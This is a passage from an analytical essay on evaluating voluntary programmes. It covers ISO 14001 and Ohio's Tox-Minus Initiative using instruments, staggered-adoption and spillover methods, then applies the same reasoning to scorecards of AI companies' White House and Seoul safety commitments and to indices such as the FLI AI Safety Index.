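Different instruments can also produce different answers, and Arimura, Darnall and colleagues warn that the usual ones may not be sufficient. In Japan, local governments' assistance programmes made facilities more likely to adopt ISO 14001, as an instrument must, but an adviser who comes to help with the paperwork may also notice a leaking pipe. The programme would then reduce waste directly, and the estimate would wrongly attribute that reduction to certification.

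Nemati and colleagues used ISO 9001, a standard for managing product quality, as their instrument. A company that already has an ISO 9001 certificate knows how ISO audits work, so it can obtain ISO 14001 more easily. They argue that ISO 9001 should not affect pollution much because it concerns customers and products. But a factory that makes fewer faulty parts uses less paint and solvent and throws less away. If better quality control reduces pollution, this instrument makes ISO 14001 look more effective than it is.

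Their data covered 678 American makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment in 2013, and only 37 of them had an ISO 14001 certificate. They suspected the effect depended on how much a facility polluted, so they used quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates the effect on average releases, while a quantile regression estimates it at chosen points in the distribution of releases, such as the median or the 90th percentile.

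| Point in the distribution of releases | Estimated effect of certification (log of releases) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −3.31 | −9.06 to 1.52 |
| Median | −1.14 | −11.36 to 2.08 |
| 75th percentile | −1.10 | −6.63 to 1.16 |
| 90th percentile | −0.31 | −5.02 to −0.25 |

Only the result at the 90th percentile is statistically significant. Nemati and colleagues conclude that certification may help reduce pollution at large firms, but that small firms might need other incentives or regulations.

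The table does not support that contrast well. The estimates are equivalent to a cut of 27 per cent at the 90th percentile and 68 per cent at the median. Nemati and colleagues report that a test rejects equal effects across the distribution, but if the effects do differ, these estimates imply the smallest percentage cut among the heaviest polluters. The estimate at the median is not significant because it is so uncertain. Even at the 90th percentile, the interval runs from a cut of 22 per cent to one of more than 99 per cent.

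The data also come from a single year, so they cannot show whether any facility polluted less after certification than before. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* is stronger in this respect because it followed 66 Swedish manufacturers with an environmental management system based on ISO 14001, and 50 without one, over 12 years. It also accounted for improvements firms had made before adopting a system. Nemati and colleagues report that it found no significant effect. With only 116 firms, it could easily have missed a small one.

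### When companies certify in different years

Newer studies use larger panels, data sets that follow the same companies over several years. *The Impact of ISO 14001 on Firm Environmental and Economic Performance*, by Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi, uses data on 583 listed companies in 46 countries from 2009 to 2018. A panel lets researchers observe companies before and after certification, but companies certify at different times. In the United States, for example, the number of certified facilities rose from 639 in 1999 to 6,071 in 2013.

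Companies often adopt at different times, which economists call staggered adoption, and this can badly distort the results of a simple fixed-effects model. The model removes stable differences between companies and any change that affects all of them in the same year. Suppose two plants would each release 100 tonnes a year without a certificate. Certification cuts a plant's releases by 10 tonnes in the first year and 30 tonnes in the second, as staff learn to use the system.

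| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, certified from year 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Plant B, certified from year 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Certification always reduces releases in this example, yet the fixed-effects model estimates its effect as zero. Between years 1 and 2, plant A's releases fall by 10 tonnes and plant B's do not change, so certification appears to cut releases by 10 tonnes. Between years 2 and 3, plant B gets its certificate and cuts 10 tonnes. But plant A, which the model now uses as the comparison, cuts 20 tonnes because its system is still improving, so certification appears to raise releases by 10 tonnes. The model averages the two comparisons and gets zero.

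The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that a simple fixed-effects estimate is a weighted average of comparisons like these. The estimate can be biased because some of the comparisons treat companies that have already adopted as non-adopters. If the effect appeared at once and then stayed the same, those comparisons would not cause bias, because an earlier adopter's releases would no longer be changing in response to its certificate. A management system is unlikely to work that way, since it is meant to help a company find more improvements every year.

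Differences between companies add to the problem, because the model may weight some companies' results much more heavily than others'. Arocena and colleagues argue that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on a company's size and on how environmentally aware its society is. If they are right, a simple fixed-effects estimate from companies in many countries would be hard to interpret, even if every company's effect stayed constant after certification.

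Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed one remedy, which estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year. Researchers compare companies that certified in 2010, for example, only with companies that had not yet certified or never did. They then average the results using weights they choose openly. If the example included a plant C that never certified and stayed at 100 tonnes, this method would find cuts of 10 and 30 tonnes at plant A and 10 tonnes at plant B, an average of about 17 tonnes.

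Other remedies work in similar ways. Researchers can build a separate data set for each year of adoption, leaving out companies that have already adopted, and then combine the data sets. Or they can estimate each company's usual level and the common year-to-year changes from observations before adoption only, and then predict what adopters would have done without the certificate.

All these methods need companies that have not adopted, so they have no comparison group once every company in a sample has certified. Staggered adoption is therefore a smaller problem for Responsible Care, which most chemical firms never joined, than for ISO 14001 in any industry where nearly every large company eventually certifies.

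The choice of comparison companies still matters. Companies that will certify later may resemble current adopters more closely than companies that never certify, because they have shown an interest in the standard. In Spain's Basque Country, for instance, firms that would soon certify were already more profitable than those that stayed uncertified. But companies close to certification may already be preparing for it, and if their pollution is already falling, the comparison understates the effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting adoption from a year or so before the certificate.

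The newer methods also let researchers plot the gap between adopters and their comparison group in each year before and after adoption. If adopters were already pulling ahead three years before they certified, the certificate probably doesn't explain their later lead. A sudden improvement in the year of certification is stronger evidence that certification had an effect, but it could still reflect selection if a plant applied because its new equipment would make the audit easy to pass.

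## Invitations and spillovers: using who was offered a programme

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, but usually not whether they are invited. If an agency invites some companies and not other similar ones, a researcher can compare the invited companies with the uninvited ones without working out why some accepted.

### Comparing the invited with the uninvited

Suppose an agency randomly invites half the firms in an industry to join a programme closed to the rest. Forty per cent of the invited firms join. Invited firms then cut their emissions by 12 per cent on average, and uninvited firms by 8 per cent.

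The difference of 4 percentage points is the effect of the offer. Statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect, a name from medical trials, where researchers compare patients by the treatment the trial assigned them, even if some never took it. If Z is 1 for an invited firm and 0 for an uninvited one,

intention-to-treat effect = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

This average includes the 60 per cent of invited firms that declined. If the invitation changed nothing at those firms, the whole difference comes from the 40 per cent that joined, so joining raised their cut by 10 percentage points (4 ÷ 0.4). This is an instrumental-variables calculation, as used in studies of Responsible Care, and the instrument here is the invitation.

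The table gives one set of figures that would produce these averages.

| | Firms that join if invited (40%) | Firms that decline (60%) | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 21% | 6% | 12% |
| Not invited | 11% | 6% | 8% |

Among invited firms, those that joined cut 15 points more than those that declined, but 5 of those points are selection bias, because the joiners would have cut 11 per cent without joining. The uninvited group contains the same mix of willing and unwilling firms, so comparing it with the whole invited group avoids the bias, even though nobody can tell which uninvited firms would have joined.

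The estimate of 10 points assumes that the offer is as good as random and that it affects firms only by leading them to join. If uninvited firms can also join, the researcher divides by the difference between the two groups' joining rates instead. The result then applies only to firms that joined because they were invited, and the researcher must also assume that the invitation put no firm off joining.

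The 4-point estimate of the offer's effect requires only that the offer was random. Suppose the letter worries every firm that receives it into cutting an extra 2 points, whether or not the firm joins. Sending the letters still raised the average cut by 4 points, but joining accounts for only 2 of them. The effect of joining on the firms that joined is then 5 points (2 ÷ 0.4), half of what the original calculation gives.

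### Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative

Ohio regularly ranked among the most polluted American states in the Toxics Release Inventory, and its government wanted a better image. In September 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of Ohio's largest emitters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative. Members set their own five-year goals and reported on their progress, and the agency offered them publicity and technical help. Forty-four of the invited facilities joined, as did nine others without a formal invitation.

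Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, tried to separate the effect of being invited from the effect of joining. They had data on air emissions up to 2012 for 48 participants and 264 other facilities, including 89 of those invited. They matched each participant with a similar non-participant and used fixed effects to compare emissions before and after the launch. The table shows what their estimates imply for a facility's yearly air emissions, compared with facilities that were not invited and did not join.

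| | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | −890,000 pounds | −708,000 pounds |
| Not invited | −579,000 pounds | 0 (comparison group) |

Facilities that declined the invitation appear to have cut 708,000 pounds more than the comparison group, which suggests that the invitation did not work only by leading facilities to join. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that facilities may have taken the letter as a warning, since they learned from it that the regulator regarded them as top emitters. If so, the state might have achieved much of the same result by writing to the largest emitters without running a programme.

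This is plausible, but the extra cut appears only when the researchers measure emissions in pounds. When they used logarithms to compare proportional changes, emissions at facilities that declined the invitation were about 3 per cent higher relative to the comparison group, a difference far from statistically significant. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these facilities concentrated on pounds because they had not set themselves percentage goals, but any cut in pounds is also a percentage cut.

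A simpler explanation is that invited facilities emitted more to begin with, by about 1.2 million pounds a year in the matched sample after adjusting for other differences. If every facility had cut its emissions by 60 per cent, the invited ones would have cut about 720,000 pounds more, even if the invitation had no effect. Cuts of about 60 per cent were common in Ohio at the time. Between 2003 and 2012, average emissions fell by 69 per cent among participants and by 63 per cent among all non-participants.

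The groups were also small, with about 34 invited facilities that declined and 14 uninvited facilities that did not join in the matched sample. Only seven uninvited facilities joined. This weakens the study's best result for joining itself, that participants cut their emissions of chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act by more than non-participants, in both pounds and percentages. The statistical model estimates that difference by comparing uninvited facilities that joined with those that did not, so the result depends on those seven.

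In Ohio, dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in joining rates gives an implausibly large estimate of the effect of joining. Before matching, Griffiths and colleagues estimate that invited facilities cut emissions by about 375,000 pounds a year more than uninvited ones. Of the invited facilities, 46 per cent joined, compared with 3 per cent of the uninvited. Dividing 375,000 by the difference, 0.43, gives an effect of about 870,000 pounds a year for each facility that the invitation persuaded to join. The programme almost certainly did not have an effect that large, because participants' average emissions fell by only 694,000 pounds in total between 2003 and 2012.

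The offer was not random, because the state chose facilities by size. The letter may also have affected facilities that never joined, but this cannot be established from these data. If anything worked in Ohio, attention from the regulator therefore remains a reasonable guess.

### Cut-offs

Ohio's ranking suggests a fairer comparison. The facilities ranked 99th and 102nd were probably much alike, but under a strict top-100 rule only the first would have received a letter. A regression discontinuity design uses such a cut-off. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes of facilities above it and another to those below, then measure the jump between the lines at the cut-off:

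effect of the offer at the cut-off = expected Y just above it − expected Y just below it

Suppose facilities just below the cut-off reduce their emissions by 20 per cent and those just above it by 26 per cent. The effect of the offer at the cut-off is then 6 percentage points. If the share that joins also rises there, from 5 to 45 per cent, joining increased the reduction by 15 percentage points (6 ÷ 0.4), provided the invitation letter had no effect of its own.

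The design requires that facilities cannot control which side of the cut-off they fall on. Ohio met this condition because it chose facilities in 2007 based on their 2005 emissions, when they could not have known about the programme. The design also avoids most of the error from regression to the mean. Some facilities in the top 100 probably had unusually high emissions in 2005, but so did some of those just outside it.

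Griffiths and colleagues rejected this design because too few facilities were near the cut-off. The 100th facility in their ranking emitted about 183,000 pounds in 2005. Only 21 invited facilities emitted between half and twice that amount, and 10 of those joined. When they centred the range on the 93rd facility instead, it contained 61 facilities, of which 25 were invited and 13 joined. They also could not reproduce the state's list of invited facilities from the emissions data, so officials had apparently used other criteria too.

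Even with more data, a comparison at the cut-off would reveal little about the largest emitters, which matter most to the state's total. It also wouldn't show whether the letter alone had an effect. The same doubt applies to Hoang and colleagues' highest estimate for 33/50, which relied on which companies the EPA invited in its first wave.

### Randomised offers

An agency can avoid the problems of a cut-off by making the offer random. It rarely has the staff to help every plant at once, so it could draw lots to decide which plants to invite this year and which next year. It could also leave the programme open to everyone and choose at random which companies receive a visit and help with the application. The visits should make some companies more likely to join.

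A lottery could also test whether attention produced the effect in Ohio. The agency could send one group of facilities a letter giving only their rank among the state's emitters, a second group the same letter with an invitation to join, and a third group nothing. Comparing the first and third groups would show the effect of attention, and comparing the first two would show what the invitation added.

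Griffiths and colleagues review more than 20 studies of American voluntary programmes and mention no randomised trial. One practical obstacle to such a trial is that many invited firms decline. If 40 per cent join, the effect of the offer is 0.4 times the effect of joining. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of firms, so the trial needs about six times as many firms (1 ÷ 0.4²) to detect the effect as reliably as if every invited firm had joined. If 13 per cent join, as in 33/50, it needs nearly 60 times as many.

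Agencies also have reason to invite the largest polluters first, and a lottery might leave them out. Agencies could reduce this risk by inviting the very largest without a lottery and drawing lots among the rest, though the trial would then give no estimate of the programme's effect on the very largest.

### When a programme changes non-adopters

A lottery makes the invited and uninvited groups alike at the start, but the programme may still affect the uninvited. An effect on organisations that did not join is called a spillover. Spillovers can make the gap between adopters and non-adopters a poor measure of what the programme achieved.

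Suppose all the firms in an industry are the same size, and each would have cut its emissions by 10 per cent without a programme. Forty per cent of the firms join the programme, which leads them to cut their emissions by 20 per cent.

| | No spillover | Non-adopters learn from adopters | Pollution shifts to non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' cut | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Non-adopters' cut | 10% | 16% | 4% |
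| Gap | 10 points | 4 points | 16 points |
| Industry's cut | 14% | 17.6% | 10.4% |
| Programme's effect on the industry | 4 points | 7.6 points | 0.4 points |

The gap is smallest where the programme achieved most, and largest where it achieved almost nothing.

Non-adopters may learn from a programme, and they may also cut pollution because they fear looking bad beside adopters. That fear is one possible reason why chemical companies outside Responsible Care improved faster than its members. Zhang and Khanna (2020) model this kind of pressure by assuming that launching a programme changes what regulators and the public demand of non-participants as well as participants.

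Spillovers in the other direction occur if adopters send their dirtiest work to suppliers outside the programme, or if the programme reduces the pressure on non-adopters. In Dawson and Segerson's model, for example, every firm avoids a tax because the members cut their emissions.

In *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, Lyon and Maxwell (2007) argue that government programmes offering publicity and technical help can spread cheap ways of reducing pollution, as long as the information is not commercially sensitive. If non-participants pick up the same methods, researchers may find no difference between the two groups after a programme's early phases, even if the programme worked. Griffiths and colleagues looked for this pattern in Ohio but found no evidence that either participants or invited facilities were further ahead in the early years.

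A programme for reusing coal ash provides a better test, because researchers could predict which non-members would benefit. Fly ash, a fine powder left over from burning coal, can replace some of the cement in concrete. The EPA started the Coal Combustion Products Partnership in 2001 to encourage power stations to sell ash instead of dumping it. Companies that buy ash could join too. Companies could join just by sending a postcard, and anyone could read the programme's case studies online.

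Comparing members with non-members may understate the partnership's effect, because plants outside it may have benefited too. The share of fly ash that power stations reused rose by about 6 percentage points after the launch, but the 127 plants whose owners joined at the start did not improve significantly more than 177 plants outside the programme. Among the plants outside it, reuse rose by 10 to 14 points in states where many buyers of ash had joined, and hardly at all in states where few had. A cement maker that learns about ash from the partnership may buy it from the nearest power station, whether or not that station is a member.

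The pattern fits a spillover well, but buyers might have joined mainly in states where the trade in ash was already growing. Non-members in those states would then have sold more ash even without the partnership.

In *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020) distinguish the effect of participating in a programme from the effect of the programme itself. They use data from 33/50 to show that ignoring spillovers can lead researchers to underestimate the programme's effect significantly. An estimate for 33/50 can therefore overstate the effect of joining, because of selection bias, while understating the programme's effect on the whole industry.

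Defenders of a programme can too easily use spillovers to explain away any disappointing result. The explanation is more credible when they predict which non-adopters should improve most, such as power stations near buyers that have joined, and the data then confirm the prediction.

### Comparing whole industries and regions

Researchers can include spillovers in their estimate by comparing all the firms in places or industries that had a programme with all the firms in those that did not. In the last example, an industry with the programme cut its emissions by 17.6 per cent when non-adopters learned from adopters. A similar industry without it would have cut them by 10 per cent, so the comparison gives the correct total effect of 7.6 percentage points.

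Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, compared American states, which had introduced pollution-prevention programmes at different times. They followed toxic releases at nearly 6,500 manufacturing facilities from 1988 to 2003, whether or not a facility had used its state's programme, so their estimate is a kind of intention-to-treat effect for whole states. They found that a programme reduced the average facility's yearly releases by 11 to 15 per cent. Bui had earlier presented an estimate of 3 to 9 per cent at the EPA's workshop.

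Know-how can also cross state borders. If it does, programmes elsewhere affect states without one, which makes those states a less reliable comparison. To allow for this, Bui and Kapon calculated the share of facilities in the same industry in other states that had access to technical help or training. They found that such spillovers made the reductions larger, and that information spread mainly within industries and less between neighbouring states.

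Some states also charged filing fees or penalised facilities for failing to report, so the state programmes were not purely voluntary. Bui and Kapon assume that the date each state acted was unrelated to its facilities' releases, but a state might have acted because its industry was already modernising. Their data also include only facilities that had to report in every year. A plant that stopped using the listed chemicals altogether would have dropped out of the data, so the study may have missed some of the programmes' greatest successes.

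Comparisons of states or industries also have far fewer independent cases than comparisons of firms. If every facility in a state gets the programme in the same year, data on 6,500 facilities provide far fewer than 6,500 independent tests. The effects of a recession or a new law that affects one state more than others can then be mistaken for effects of its programme.

An agency could measure both the total effect of invitations and their spillovers by drawing lots twice. It would first choose regions at random, then invite a random share of the firms in them, say 80 per cent, and none elsewhere. Comparing all firms in the chosen regions with firms elsewhere would give the total effect, and comparing only the uninvited firms in the chosen regions with firms elsewhere would give the spillover. But if information spreads within industries across the whole country, as Bui and Kapon found, it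 would also reach firms in the other regions, and both estimates would miss that part of the effect.

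## What scorecards of AI companies' commitments show

AI companies chose whether to make safety commitments rather than being assigned at random, and no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory records how carefully each company tests its models. Researchers have instead produced scorecards, which grade companies largely on what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

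In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about generative AI. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the three-page text of the commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about a company's conduct.

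| Commitment | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming, which means attacking one's own models to find dangerous behaviour | 3 |
| Sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | 3 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| Reporting publicly on models' capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 7 |
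| Research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 |
| Using AI to address society's greatest challenges | 3 |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

Some of these promises are easy to check, such as paying outsiders who find flaws in a company's AI systems. Others are so vague that almost any company could claim to have kept them. Signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", to advancing privacy and to protecting children, but the text sets no standard for any of these. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the companies, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to tell the public anything.

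The July version was also narrow, covering only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a signatory that never overtook GPT-4 could comply without doing anything. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The commitments survived the change of administration, and the White House and leading AI companies have since released another voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026) broadly welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

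At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

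The companies kept a lot of discretion. They set their own thresholds and can change their approach if they explain why. The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies four of their undertakings, including the one to assess risks during training.

The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed eight existing practices, which match the White House list almost item by item. Nine of the 16 had signed both sets of commitments. If one of those nine improved its red-teaming in late 2024, nobody could tell which set caused the improvement, or whether either did.

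### How Wang and colleagues awarded points

Wang and colleagues scored each of 16 companies on 30 indicators. A company earned a point if they found a document it had published by the end of 2024 that showed it had met the indicator. They did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship. They searched the companies' documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more.

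Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 per cent. All four then discussed the other 117. Some of the initial agreement could be chance, because the two awarded about half of all possible points, and two people guessing at that rate would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, and they published a justification for every score so that readers can check it.

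A zero means that the scorers found no adequate evidence, not that the company had done nothing. For example, the point for empowering a trust and safety team required documents showing that the team had resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection earned it. OpenAI and Anthropic probably missed it because they had not documented this well enough, not because their teams had neither.

The method can also produce generous scores, because companies earned a point for a constructive step even if they did something else that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

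A commitment that did not apply to a company could raise or lower its score. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. But companies that largely do not develop models got zero for failing to document how they protect model weights. Full marks for the sound and image commitment are worth 4 of the 30 points. A company that scored 11 points (37 per cent) but got 4 of them because it makes no such models earned only 7 of the 26 points that applied to it (27 per cent).

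### The scores and the gap between cohorts

The average score was between 52 and 54 per cent, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Security of model weights had the lowest average, at 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three. The low scores are worrying if they reflect poor security, but companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

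Companies averaged 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and eight scored zero. This low average is harder to excuse, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to publicise it.

Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, making this the best-kept commitment on the list. It probably also changed behaviour the least, because, as Wang and colleagues note, the market already encourages companies to tell customers what their models can do.

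The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent. The eight that signed in September averaged 42.5 per cent in the preprint and 44.6 per cent in Wang and colleagues' published version. This gap does not measure the effect of the commitments, because both groups had signed. At most it could reflect the effect of signing two months earlier, which cannot plausibly be so large. If two months raised a company's score by 26 points, it would go from zero to 100 per cent in about eight months, yet the September group still averaged below 50 per cent after at least 15 months.

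Selection is a much better explanation. The first group included the developers of GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, models that the July text used to define the frontier, while the second included companies that mainly sell software or data services. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Inflection also signed in July but scored 37 per cent, the same as Adobe and Palantir.

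The other six July signatories took the top six places. They were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety. Membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, so the link between membership and high scores is partly a result of how the companies were scored.

An earlier check gave similar results. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and on outside reporting. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both checks relied on the companies' own accounts.

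### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitment is simpler to test, because it set a deadline of February 2025 for companies to publish a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows which companies had done so as of early 2025.

| | Original 16 signatories |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
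| Had published something related | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Had not published a framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Four companies joined after the summit. Of these, Magic had published a framework, while 01.AI, Minimax and Nvidia had not.

Publishing a framework did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), which tracks AI companies' promises, judged that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed to keep at least part of it.

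The dates suggest that the Seoul promise affected whether companies published frameworks. Companies had begun issuing them before the promise, in September 2023. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says its original August 2024 edition covered only three policies, so most of the ten must have appeared in the months before the deadline or close to it. Companies rarely have a commercial reason to publish such a document in a particular month. They might still have published later without the promise, perhaps to prepare for European regulation, so the promise may have affected when companies published more than how many did.

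By December 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted frameworks from 12 of them. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three elements. So 60 per cent of signatories had complied if having a framework is enough, but only 30 per cent if it must contain these main elements of the promise. The lower figure may slightly understate compliance, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds that are not based on capabilities.

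Graders who assessed the frameworks' quality were harsher still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could improve a lot by borrowing from one another. The review graded only the documents, so its scores don't show whether companies follow their frameworks.

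Rankings also depend on what the graders count. The same review gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Other scorecards count safety research and model documentation as well as the framework.

### Two wider indices

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas that range from risk assessment to governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table also shows whether each company had signed at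 Seoul.

| Company | Score | Grade | Signed at Seoul | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.88 | D− | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
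| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

Unlike the White House scorecard, this index includes companies that did not sign. The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but that gap is very weak evidence that signing changes behaviour. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company signed at Seoul. Both non-signatories are Chinese, and the one Chinese signatory, Z.ai, scored almost exactly the same as Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign. The lowest score went to Mistral, a signatory.

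The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the graders more to credit and is itself one of the indicators. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Its objection is somewhat persuasive for indicators about controlling how people use a model, but much less so for those about whether the company tested the model before release.

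Since the previous edition, in December 2025, four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents these changes as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding. The weaker promises are better evidence of this than the grades, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, that could have lowered some grades on their own.

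The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with an average score of 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Yet IBM had earned only 53 per cent on the White House commitments and had not published a frontier safety framework by the Seoul deadline, so a company's openness about its models is a poor indicator of whether it keeps its safety promises.

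The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The lower 2025 average is not directly comparable with these, because the index team had changed the indicators and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, raised the standard for several of them. The team had also added some secretive companies, but these cannot account for all of the fall, since Meta's score dropped by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Some companies had also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

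Wan and colleagues also found that signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than non-signatories. A gap of this size could easily arise if companies that would have scored higher anyway were more likely to sign.

### How much a score of 52 per cent leaves open

The average White House score is an estimate of what signatories did after signing, but what they would have scored without the commitments is unknown. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so they have no comparison group, nor do they have scores from before July 2023. The transparency index cannot supply those earlier scores, since its first edition came out in October 2023.

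All that is certain about the missing score is that it lies between 0 and 100 per cent. The effect of the commitments must therefore satisfy

52 − 100 ≤ effect ≤ 52 − 0

which puts it anywhere from −48 to +52 percentage points. At the upper limit, the companies would have done nothing on the list without the commitments. At the lower limit, they would have done everything, and signing held them back, perhaps by letting them settle for a minimum. Neither extreme is believable, but the scores cannot rule them out.

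A higher score shifts this range upward, but it stays 100 points wide. The effect lies between −17 and +83 points for OpenAI, and between −87 and +13 for Apple. Even a perfect score would give a range of 0 to +100, which is still compatible with no effect.

The range can be narrowed only with further assumptions or evidence. Assuming that signing did not make companies do less raises the lower limit to zero. Companies would also have scored some points without the commitments. About eight made no models that produce sound or images, so each got four points automatically. Those 32 points, out of 480, account for roughly 7 percentage points of the average. If every company would have advertised its models' capabilities anyway, the upper limit falls by another 3 percentage points. The effect then lies between 0 and about 42 percentage points, which is still too wide a range to show whether the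 programme was useless or very successful.

Dating the evidence for every point would help more, because researchers could then subtract the points that companies had already earned when they signed. Wang and colleagues used an AI search to find what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and 18 months before Apple did. Their references also include two Meta pages from 2022, one about using AI against climate change and one about training students. Such pages could earn points under the last commitment, but Meta cannot have published them in response to a promise it made in 2023. The points left after subtraction would still include some for things that companies would have done later anyway.

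These ranges cover only documented conduct. If companies did work they did not publish, their true average was higher than 52 per cent, and the effect of signing on actual conduct could be as large as 100 points. If some of the work they described never happened, the true average was lower, and the effect could be below the lower limit of −48 points. Signing might also lead a company to publish more about work it was already doing, which would raise its score without any change in its conduct.

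Wang and colleagues do not claim to have measured whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. They recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. A company's own report could establish what it did and when, but not what it would have done without the commitment.

### Whether scoring creates pressure

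Defenders of scorecards can reply that grading companies is meant to change their behaviour, whatever it reveals about past promises. A rubric gives a vague commitment a definite meaning, and a public ranking embarrasses whoever comes last. The first Toxics Release Inventory figures similarly embarrassed Monsanto into promising large cuts in its toxic emissions.

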